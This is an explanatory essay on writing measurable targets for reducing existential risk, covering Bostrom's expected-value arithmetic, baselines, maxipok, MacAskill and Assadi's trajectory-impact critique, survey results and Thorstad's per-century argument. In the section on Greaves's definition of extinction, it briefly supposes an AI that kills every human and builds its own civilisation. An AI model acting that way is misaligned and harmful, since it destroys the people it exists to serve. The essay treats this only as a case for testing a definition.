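# How to specify and evaluate targets for small reductions in existential risk

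## Why "reduce existential risk" is an incomplete target

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation would count, but a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not if the survivors could rebuild. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period, for example 10% over the next hundred years.

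Natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions contribute to that probability, though probably not much. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) argued that because humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, one is unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. Humanity has no such record of surviving new technologies, and Bostrom attributed most of the risk to them. He wrote that people who had studied the question typically estimated the risk this century at 10–20%, and that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

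A small field now works toward a goal usually called "reducing existential risk". Institutions in the field have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, according to *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter about the field. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an introduction from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, proposes survival as civilisation's first priority.

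"Reduce existential risk" works as a statement of priorities, but it is incomplete as a target, meaning a sentence that one person writes down and another person later judges a plan against. Suppose a plan lowers the risk from 10% to 9.999999%. Strictly speaking, it has met the target, and so would nearly any plan with some effect in the right direction. Whether anyone should care about a reduction this small is harder to judge than it seems, because one well-known calculation puts its value at a hundred million lives.

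### The measures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes several meanings of "risk", including the cause of an unwanted event, the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be. A target is easiest to write and check if "risk" means only the probability, with severity recorded separately.

Multiplying the two columns gives an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* uses the example of a language model that gives incorrect medical advice. If it does so in 1% of consultations, and the average liability claim costs 500,000 dollars, the expected cost is 5,000 dollars per consultation, even though nearly all consultations cost nothing and a few cost far more.

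For catastrophes, the expected outcome differs greatly from the most likely one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers an experiment with a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. The most likely number of deaths is zero, but with the paper's world population figure of about six billion, a one in six billion chance of destruction means one expected death. The paper treats the expected number of deaths as the right measure of how serious the risk is, and most of the large claims about existential risk depend on the same choice.

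The target also needs a baseline, which is what would happen, and how large the risk would be, without the plan being judged. Suppose the risk is 10% today, and a treaty that governments will sign anyway will lower it to 9%. If a new plan would lower it further, to 8.9%, the plan's baseline is 9% and it removes 0.1 percentage points. Measuring from today's 10% would credit the plan with 1.1 points, eleven times as much.

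*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a paper about artificial agents, defines its baseline in much the same way, as the value attained from the world's present state if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below the baseline is detrimental, but the paper points out that detrimental performance can be far from catastrophic, and that a baseline cannot separate the two without some notion of degree. Similarly, a result better than the baseline shows that a plan helps, but not whether it helps enough to be worth pursuing.

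People commonly express the degree of reduction in absolute or relative terms. The absolute reduction is the old risk minus the new one, in percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 9% is a reduction of one point. The relative reduction is the share of the old risk that the plan removes, which is a tenth for the same fall. For small absolute changes, people use the basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a fall from 10% to 9.99% is one basis point.

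These measures come apart badly when people disagree about the starting level, and they do disagree. 80,000 Hours describes a survey in which the social scientist Spencer Greenberg asked Americans for the chance of human extinction within 50 years. Over 30% of them guessed less than 1 in 10 million. Now promise to remove a tenth of the risk. For someone who accepts the 10–20% that Bostrom reported, this is an absolute reduction of one or two percentage points. For the survey respondents it is less than 1 in 100 million. (The two starting figures aren't even about the same thing. Greenberg asked about extinction over 50 years, while Bostrom's range covers every kind of existential catastrophe over a century.)

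### A hundred million lives from a millionth of a point

One in 100 million is also the number in Bostrom's calculation. It is short enough to give in full.

1. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom takes this figure from the philosopher Derek Parfit.
2. At least a billion people could live on it sustainably at any one time. A billion people for a billion years is 10¹⁸ years of human life.
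3. At roughly a hundred years per life, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. An existential catastrophe would forfeit them.
4. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸.
5. Multiply the lives by the reduction: 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a plan that takes the risk from 10% to 9.999999%, a reduction of a ten-thousandth of a basis point, is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. By this reckoning, it would be one of the great achievements in human history. Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers. He recommends that altruists follow maxipok, a rule of thumb that says to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

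Parfit gave the reason for counting future lives. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends a history that has barely begun. Most people, he believed, would disagree. If he was right, the roughly eight billion people alive today make almost no difference to the calculation, and the result depends almost entirely on step 3.

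The arithmetic holds given its assumptions, several of which Bostrom states. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He offers this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and doesn't try to settle whether the class is correct. The calculation also credits the plan with the entire billion years, which assumes that surviving this one danger secures everything afterwards. David Thorstad starts from this passage when he argues, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that such estimates are inflated.

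### What the objection gets right

People on internet forums have objected more bluntly that some reductions would be too small to feel worthwhile to anyone, even people who call reducing existential risk their life's work. Such a reduction would still meet the goal as worded, so the goal doesn't fully specify what its holder cares about.

As a reply to Bostrom, this argument is weak. It relies on how a tiny reduction feels, and a defender of the calculation can answer that we multiply because people have bad intuitions about numbers like 10⁻⁸.

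"Reduce existential risk" is an incomplete target even if Bostrom is right about everything, because the size of the reduction still matters. If we accept his conservative figure of 10¹⁶ lives, a reduction of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth one life in expectation, and a reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ is worth a tenth of a life. If the same money could save a thousand people for certain, a plan must reduce the risk by more than 10⁻¹³ to be the better use of the money. That threshold is extremely low, but some plans will fall below it. Bostrom writes that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction has more expected value than any "ordinary" good, such as saving a billion lives. His conservative figure doesn't support that, since it makes a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point worth 100 million lives, a tenth of that billion.

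Bostrom's estimate for a future of minds that run on computers is larger still, at the equivalent of 10⁵² ordinary lives. Using it lowers the smallest worthwhile reduction in the example from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁴⁹, a change of 36 orders of magnitude, even though the plan, the money and the thousand people are the same. Bostrom and the forum critics disagree enormously about where this threshold lies, but both need one, and "reduce existential risk" doesn't specify it.

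The missing minimum is one of three gaps that the objection brings to light:

- The goal has no minimum, so a plan can succeed by an amount that its own backers would think worthless.
- It has no rule for adding plans together, so nobody can say whether a thousand researchers who could each remove a tenth of a percentage point would between them remove a hundred points.
- It has no tie to the outcome that people value, which is a surviving and flourishing humanity, so a planner can work on the estimate and lose sight of the thing it estimates.

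The last gap is partly about motivation, since a person who aims only to lower a probability slightly may settle for a plan thought up in five minutes. It is also about definition. Bostrom notes that the definition of an existential catastrophe does not imply that it is bad all things considered. He thinks it would be bad in most cases, but grants that some theories of value would find certain extinction scenarios relatively benign. He also says that nobody can determine how serious a risk is before specifying a standard of evaluation. A target that names only the risk is therefore incomplete because it lacks that standard.

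### The parts of a complete target

A complete target should let someone judge a plan against it without asking the author what it meant. Adding a number to "reduce existential risk" is not enough, because a complete target requires eight things.

1. The outcome to prevent, because a plan that guards against extinction may do nothing about a permanent collapse.
2. The measure, because "a tenth of the risk" is a whole percentage point if the risk is 10% and one basis point if the risk is 0.1%.
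3. The period, because a plan that only delays a catastrophe from 2090 to 2110 looks like a triumph over this century and achieves nothing over two.
4. The baseline, because without one a plan gets credit for improvements that were coming anyway.
5. The minimum reduction, because some effects are too small to justify what they cost.
6. The tolerable remainder, because a plan can cut the risk by an impressive amount and still leave more of it than anyone should accept.
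7. The method of estimate, because nobody can observe a change in existential risk directly, and different methods will give different answers for the same plan.
8. The rule for sharing credit, because two funders who each claim the whole of a joint result will together report twice what happened.

A target first needs to specify the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as three endpoints: biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of meaningful human influence. It assigns each its own probability of avoidance. A minimum reduction of one basis point therefore means something different for each endpoint and for the three combined. A target also needs to specify the period. A 10% risk over a decade is an emergency by any standard, but a 10% risk over ten thousand years is much less alarming, so a level of remaining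 risk that is tolerable over the longer period may not be tolerable over the shorter one.

People who write targets seem most likely to leave out how much risk they would tolerate, perhaps because naming an acceptable chance of extinction is unpleasant. But the risk can't be reduced to zero. Bostrom's example is a vacuum phase transition, a change in the state of space itself, which could have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and might reach Earth at any moment. No plan can reduce that risk, so anyone who sets a target accepts some remaining risk, even if they don't state how much.

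The method of estimation matters most when the claimed reduction is tiny. Bostrom warns that when an analysis gives a very small probability for some disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a crucial flaw may be much larger than the probability it reports. If the reported probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is wrong and the disaster would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the possible error alone contributes one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The same problem applies to small benefits. If a plan is claimed to lower the risk by 10⁻⁸, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of backfiring and raising it by a basis point (10⁻⁴), the possible backfire adds 10⁻⁷ to the expected risk, ten times the claimed reduction.

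## Choosing the outcome that the target protects

The target can be to avoid human extinction, or to avoid existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and other permanent disasters. It can also be to raise the expected value of the future, which includes every lasting improvement, even those unrelated to catastrophes. Broader outcomes leave out less but are harder to measure.

### Avoiding extinction

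In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) defines the relevant kind of extinction as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The definition includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. It refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" because Homo sapiens could disappear by evolving into a different species, which need not be bad, and an empty Earth would not be a catastrophe if our descendants had all moved to other planets.

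These corrections hardly matter over a single century, except in a scenario where artificial intelligence kills every human and builds a civilisation of its own. Humans would be extinct, but on Greaves's wording, whether this counts as extinction depends on whether the machines are sentient. Anyone who writes "extinction" into a target should say whether they mean human extinction or extinction in Greaves's sense.

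The larger problem is that an extinction target excludes catastrophes that humanity survives. Greaves gives three examples: a war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. A plan that prevented any of these would get no credit toward the target.

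The best argument for using extinction anyway is that forecasts of it exist. People debating these targets online have pointed out that forecasters have estimated the chance of extinction and of losing a given share of the world's population. The evidence on permanent losses without extinction is so thin that nobody may ever be able to tell whether a plan reduced them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 80 experts whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction this century. A planner can start from that estimate, but it is still an opinion, and nobody would survive extinction to confirm a forecast of it, whereas survivors could check a forecast that a tenth of the population will die.

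Population loss may also deserve more weight than Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars gives it. His argument relies on the survivors rebuilding, so that a war that kills 99% of people does relatively little damage in the very long run. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept the ethics of that argument but dispute its demographic assumptions. They compare catastrophes by dividing the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction, because both shares are 100%. If humanity always recovers from smaller catastrophes, the ratio for each of them is below 1.

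Whether humanity recovers depends on what determines how many children people have. Suppose half of humanity dies.

- If social norms fix the size of families, the population stays at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is 1.
- If land and other natural resources limit the population, as Malthus thought, the survivors have more each, raise more children and fill the gap. The ratio is below 1.
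- In a model by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages, so time spent on children costs parents more income, and the population can shrink further. Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of this model gives ratios above 1 for catastrophes that kill more than about 13% of people, though they claim only that such ratios are possible.

Their firmest result, which doesn't depend on a calibration, is that if a nuclear war destroys half the people and half the capital, such as factories and houses, the population stays at half of what it would have been without the war. Each survivor has about as much capital as before and earns about the same wage, so survivors have no economic reason to raise larger families.

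For this to matter over millions of years, the models must hold for as long as humanity lasts, which is a strong assumption for a theory of fertility. But recovery is also an assumption, and preventing the war in the example doesn't count toward a target that covers only extinction. In practice, the choice of target may make only a modest difference, because few plans affect extinction alone. For example, a forum summary of the chapter notes that pandemic preparedness lowers the probability of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level pandemics.

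### Avoiding existential catastrophe

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets that far.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
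- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there with good prospects and then permanently ruins them.

This covers Greaves's three examples if the losses are large enough. But using it requires someone to judge whether a loss is permanent and whether it is large enough, and both judgments are difficult.

The first issue is permanence. If the definition of an existential catastrophe requires an actual loss of most of the future's value, Greaves notes that nobody could be certain at the time whether a totalitarian regime's seizure of the whole world was one, because the regime might turn out to be short-lived. The same definition would also include absurd cases. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. If that led by some unpredictable route to a permanent tyranny a century later, the definition would count the help as an existential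 catastrophe.

Greaves suggests that a definition by expected value may be more natural. An event then counts as an existential catastrophe if, given what people can know, it lowers the expected value of the future by about as much as extinction would. Under this definition, the regime counts immediately if it looks likely to last, and the help across the road doesn't count. The drawback is that two well-informed people who assign different probabilities can disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has already happened.

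The definition also measures other outcomes against extinction, so it works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. That follows easily if the value of the world is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Someone who holds such a view may still dread a permanent tyranny, but will need another way to measure how bad it would be.

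The size of the loss is just as hard to define. Bostrom's wording requires the destruction of humanity's potential to be "permanent and drastic", and people have tried to replace "drastic" with a number. One proposal in an online discussion was to count any permanent fall below 90% of an optimal future. Another participant rejected a similar proposal with a 50% cut-off, because the expected value of the future may already be below half of what humanity is capable of. That objection is serious, because if surviving futures are worth 10% of the best one on average, and none is worse than nothing, at most one in nine can reach 90%. The rest would count as existential catastrophes, including some that people today would find wonderful.

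### Raising the expected value of the future

In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025), a philosopher who writes for the research organisation Forethought, separates the chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if we do survive. As an illustration, he puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value at 10% of the best feasible future. He believes the average value is roughly 10%.

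On these numbers, eliminating the entire risk raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Since a surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, the expected gain is 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, raises the value of each from 10% to 100%, for an expected gain of 72%. Raising that value from 10% to just 12.5% would match the gain from eliminating existential risk.

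A target defined by expected value covers, in principle, everything of value. A plan could therefore earn credit for improvements that the other two outcomes exclude, such as better institutions, wiser decisions about who owns resources in space, and fair treatment of digital minds if anyone creates them. A plan that saved humanity but made its future worse would lose credit.

But nobody can measure it, because a judge would have to settle on a moral theory, then estimate the worth of all possible futures and how much one plan changes that worth. MacAskill's figures are illustrations close to his personal views. He also concedes that it is probably harder to make progress on the future's quality than on survival, and calls this the strongest argument against his position. The gap between 2% and 72% compares two complete solutions, so it is little help in estimating what the next million dollars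 would buy.

### What maxipok leaves out

Bostrom's maxipok offers most of the benefits of the widest outcome without requiring anyone to measure that outcome. An altruist who follows it maximises the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe, and doesn't need to compare good futures.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this loses too much. They show what it loses with a formula for the impact of an action x, measured against a baseline action b in which someone simply wastes the time or money:

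ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- ΔEVx is the change in expected value that the action brings about.
- Px is the probability of no existential catastrophe with the action, and Pb is the same probability with the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future with the action, given that no existential catastrophe happens. Kb is the same for the baseline.

If a future after an existential catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value is PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting PxKb, gives the formula's two terms. MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact and Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact. Maxipok covers only existential impact.

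In the main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone, and the choice is whether to establish a strong world government. Doing so would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

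We set Kb to 1 and ignore all other risks. Without the world government, Pb is 0.99. With it, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95.

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Anyone who follows maxipok will choose the world government, and the future will be worse in expectation.

The example is a little unfair because it counts the world government's benefit for one century and its harm forever. If the 1% risk came back every century without the government, the chance of surviving six centuries would be about 94.1%. That is less than the 95% of value that remains under the government, so the government would be the better choice.

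The point still holds, though, and it is especially awkward for small reductions. If survival is otherwise likely, a plan that removes one basis point of existential risk does net harm if it lowers the value of surviving futures by more than about 0.01%. Nobody can estimate the value of the future that precisely, so it's no use requiring a net figure for every plan. A judge can still check whether a plan works in a way that might plausibly make surviving futures worse, such as by concentrating power. A vaccine stockpile easily passes this check, but the world government fails it.

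### Do futures fall into two groups?

Maxipok would be safe if trajectory impact were always negligible. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi define a stricter claim, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that the value of the future is almost certain to be either close to zero or close to some very high figure, and that no action can move it to a point in between. If Dichotomy is true and the differences within each group are also small, trajectory impact is negligible and Kx is nearly equal to Kb for every action. The world-government case could then never arise, because one surviving future could not be 5% worse than another. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy and reject them all.

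One possibility is that any society decent enough to reach 1% of the possible value will keep improving until it reaches 90%. Wealth might help, because once people are rich enough to satisfy their selfish desires, even a weak wish to do good could direct the rest of their spending.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that they can't change his mind. Wealth doesn't guarantee that people will pursue what is good either. Some selfish desires are never satisfied, such as the desire to live as long as possible, and people who do spend their fortunes on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to their favourite god. These examples show that convergence could fail, but not how often it would.

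Another argument is that value has a low ceiling. Many of us would say that a peaceful world of a hundred billion free and happy people is already close to as good as things can get, and wouldn't gamble it for a small chance of something grander. If the ceiling is that low, most futures in which humanity survives might end up near it.

For this to work, the ceiling must be low enough for most futures to reach and high enough that the present world isn't already there. A worse problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a floor. A hell with ten times as many victims looks about ten times as bad, so surviving futures could range from excellent to unimaginably terrible instead of falling into two groups. MacAskill and Assadi argue that about 10²² star systems are within reach, and that the worst possible use of all of them would be more than 10²² times as bad as a utopia near the ceiling is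 good. A one in 10²² chance of that outcome would then be enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so a ceiling on goodness without a floor on badness doesn't support maxipok.

The last argument is that the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest. "Valorium" is whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If nearly everything else that people are likely to produce has less than a thousandth of its value, then a future without valorium is close to worthless compared with one that has it.

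The evidence on this is thin and mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. They think the assumption would fail either way, because different groups may divide up the resources of space. If a group that makes valorium controls 30% of those resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and slightly increasing that group's share makes the future slightly better.

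This is their strongest point, since it holds even if good societies tend to improve, as long as some groups never start. However, it assumes there are fairly few groups. A reader who discussed the paper online argued that if there were a vast number, the differences would average out. Total value would then be much the same in every future that reached the division, and hard for anyone to change, so the sensible priority would be to survive until then.

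MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who thinks futures might fall into two groups, but might instead be spread smoothly, should expect a mixture of the two patterns, which isn't sharply divided. They admit that this argument fails if the stakes are much higher when futures do fall into two groups, because that possibility would dominate the average. They reply that, by the same reasoning, ever more extreme theories of value would dominate, each less likely than the last but with still higher stakes.

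Even if the two-group assumption is false, trajectory impact might not last. Dictatorships fall and values change, so perhaps the effects of everything short of extinction fade over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi disagree because they expect opportunities for lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves and check the copies against the original. Groups that settle distant star systems could probably defend them forever. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. That is a judgment about technology nobody has built yet, and readers who find it implausible have a reason to keep extinction as their outcome.

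### A minimum of 0.1%

Instead of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists work on "grand challenges", which are events whose surrounding decisions alter the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The world-government decision would qualify, since it would alter that value by about 4%.

The paper's main argument doesn't derive the 0.1% figure, and Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, repeats it without a derivation. Neither gives a reason to choose 0.1% over 0.05% or 1%. It looks like a round number that separates large issues from small ones, and nothing else in the paper's case depends on it.

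A funder who used the 0.1% criterion as a minimum for individual plans would be misusing it, because it applies to a whole event and all the decisions around it. If existential risk is 10–20%, a 0.1% change in expected value is equivalent to removing 8 or 9 basis points of risk, so a plan that removed one basis point would fall far short. Suppose a treaty on space resources could change the value of the future by 1%, and a research team could make a good treaty one percentage point more likely. The treaty would easily qualify as a grand challenge, but the team's contribution would be 0.01%. The team's work might still be excellent value, depending on its cost, which the criterion doesn't include. The result also depends on how someone draws the boundaries of an event. If one grand challenge is split into twenty separate decisions, each may fall below 0.1%.

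Measurement is no easier either. If surviving futures are worth on average 10% of the best future, raising that average to 10.01% is a relative change of 0.1%, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could be used to distinguish the two averages.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Readers of the argument against maxipok raised a more basic objection online. Maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes little sense to call it false. Bostrom described it as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". A heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, so it should be judged by how often it gives a good one compared with other heuristics that the same people could follow. On this view, the world-government case proves very little. To replace maxipok, its critics would have to show that people who tried to improve lock-in would do better in practice, which MacAskill and Assadi don't try to do.

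The same commenter offered a weaker version of the two-group assumption. On this version, most of the things that could lock in, with predictable and harmful effects on the long-run future, would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore already count as existential catastrophes, and people following maxipok would tend to avoid them. There are exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a worthless one, but they don't undermine maxipok if they are rare. The disagreement therefore depends on how common mild but permanent losses are. It is easy to construct an example with a permanent 5% loss, but nobody knows whether real institutions produce such losses.

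Another reader pointed out that survival is much easier to agree on than which values or decision procedures to make permanent. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, because that promise doesn't commit them to anyone's vision of the future. This seems decisive for a target that rival governments must share, but it matters less for a private funder, who doesn't need anyone's agreement.

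A reader of Forethought's summary complained that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when people can't even agree whether to slow AI development or press on with it. This is true, but it applies equally to the alternatives. Someone who doesn't know which policy makes extinction less likely can't say which one makes the surviving futures 0.1% better either.

For most targets, extinction or a stated population loss seems the best outcome to quantify. The author can list and define other existential catastrophes separately, and add a check for plans that might make surviving futures worse. A target built this way will underrate plans that improve institutions or values, because a probability of survival doesn't measure those improvements. People who fund such plans need a different target.

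### How bad people think extinction is

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two nuclear wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

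The researchers tried four other versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. In the fourth, the utopian version, survivors went on to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Two smaller groups saw only the plain and utopian versions: 196 Oxford students, and 71 people recruited through effective altruism channels who named existential risk as their most important cause.

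| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they are not prompted. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the immediate deaths and neglected the long-term consequences. The British figures fit this explanation well. The sterility version made no statistically significant difference in the American sample, which weakens the part of the explanation about immediate harm. The last column comes from only 65 answers by people who had already chosen the cause, so it is better evidence of who joins the field than of what people would conclude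 on reflection.

These results can't settle which outcome a target should protect. The utopian version assumes that the survivors recover and that the future is wonderful, which are among the points that MacAskill, Alexandrie and Eden dispute. It shows that most people accept Parfit's conclusion when told to assume his optimism is justified. No version included a stagnant civilisation or a permanent dictatorship, so the results don't help in choosing between extinction and the wider outcomes. They do show that a public target framed around extinction will rest on a reason that most people don't think of unprompted.

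Coleman and colleagues later ran five studies, four in the United States and one in China, none of which compared extinction with near-extinction. In three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next century would be bad, fewer than 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

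Survey answers about the priority of extinction risk depended heavily on the question. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that priority, 71% gave a probability higher than their own estimate of the risk. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers. In a further experiment with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value had no detectable effect on how highly they ranked extinction risk against other issues, although it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. Someone could use these figures to claim public support for several different targets.

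## Choosing the measure and the time period

A target needs a number as well as a named outcome, and the choice of unit can change which plan looks best. Suppose the outcome is human survival, and three plans each raise its probability by one percentage point from different starting levels. The table also scores each plan by the share of the risk it removes and by log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of survival to the probability of catastrophe.

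| Chance of survival | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Gain in natural log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1 point | 1% | 0.70 |
| From 50% to 51% | 1 point | 2% | 0.04 |
| From 98% to 99% | 1 point | 50% | 0.70 |

The plans all reduce risk by the same number of percentage points. The last plan achieves by far the largest relative reduction, because it halves the remaining risk. The first and last plans reduce the log odds equally, and the middle plan reduces them by about a seventeenth as much.

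If survival is equally valuable in all three cases, the plans are equally good, because each adds one hundredth of that value in expectation. This is a strong reason to write the target in percentage points or basis points. Any argument for another unit has to rely on something besides expected value.

### Log odds

The best-known advocate of log odds is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks humanity will probably not survive advanced AI. He offered them as the unit for what he called dying with dignity. He reasoned that when survival is very unlikely, the curve relating effort to success is nearly flat, so even excellent work barely changes the probability of survival. People who measure their work by that change may give up or convince themselves that some desperate scheme will save everyone.

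Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000, and ten pieces of work would each double them. Together they would raise the chance of survival from about 0.1% to just over 50%. Measured in percentage points, the first piece adds a tenth of a point and the last adds almost 17, although the result needs all ten. Measured in log odds, each piece adds the same amount, 0.69.

Yudkowsky compares this to gambling. Someone who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, even though the bet raises their expected wealth by 2%, because a loss would leave them with nothing to bet. Likewise, he argues, it makes sense to aim for higher log odds in the short run if the chance of success is low, there will be more opportunities to multiply the odds, and nobody expects an opportunity to raise the probability by a large amount all at once.

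The objection to using log odds is that expected value depends on the probability itself. A reader of Yudkowsky's proposal gave the example of choosing between a flat 0.5% chance of survival and a coin toss that makes the chance either 0.1% or 1%. The coin toss is better because it gives an overall chance of 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a 0.32% chance, so anyone who maximises average log odds will choose the flat 0.5% and make extinction more likely.

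The same person would also pay to avoid learning how large the risk is. If the chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, a free investigation that reveals which will lower the log odds of survival on average, even though it doesn't change the danger.

Log odds also don't show how much a plan's benefit depends on the starting chance of survival. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks it might be 50%. A plan that doubles the odds adds about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second, though the gain in log odds is the same. Nearly all of the plan's expected benefit comes from the possibility that the funder is too pessimistic, which is a good reason to prefer plans that work well in the second case.

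Log odds are therefore useful for tracking progress in a long project that is currently unlikely to succeed. Yudkowsky's argument for them is about the short run. A target used to choose between plans should be in percentage points, with the starting level stated so that readers can calculate the other measures.

### From one century to a billion years

Existential risk comes back in every period, so it also matters how much time a percentage covers. Period risk is the risk within one period, such as a century, and cumulative risk is the risk that a catastrophe happens at least once over many periods. If the period risk rP is the same in each of N periods, the cumulative risk is:

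rC = 1 − (1 − rP)^N

If the existential risk in each period is rP, humanity survives N periods with probability (1 − rP)^N, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − rP)^N. For example, a risk of 1% per century adds up to 63% over 100 centuries, and a risk of 20% per century adds up to 89% over 10 centuries.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this formula against Bostrom's claim that removing a millionth of a percentage point of risk is worth a hundred million lives. (This was a working paper, and Thorstad published the article in the journal *Ethics* in 2024.) Bostrom multiplies the reduction of 10⁻⁸ by all the lives of the next billion years, so he must mean a reduction in the cumulative risk over a billion years, which is ten million centuries. A plan can't raise the chance of surviving that long by 10⁻⁸ unless the chance is at least 10⁻⁸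 afterwards:

(1 − rP)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

Taking logarithms gives an upper limit on rP of about ln(10⁸)/10⁷, or 1.8 in a million per century. The working paper gives 1.6 in a million, which is the answer for a survival chance of 10⁻⁷, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Many people in the field put the risk this century at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the chance of lasting a billion years would have nearly a million zeros after the decimal point.

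Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's reduction looks tiny but is enormous when expressed per century. Most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive today can influence, and even a few careless generations could undo what all the others achieved.

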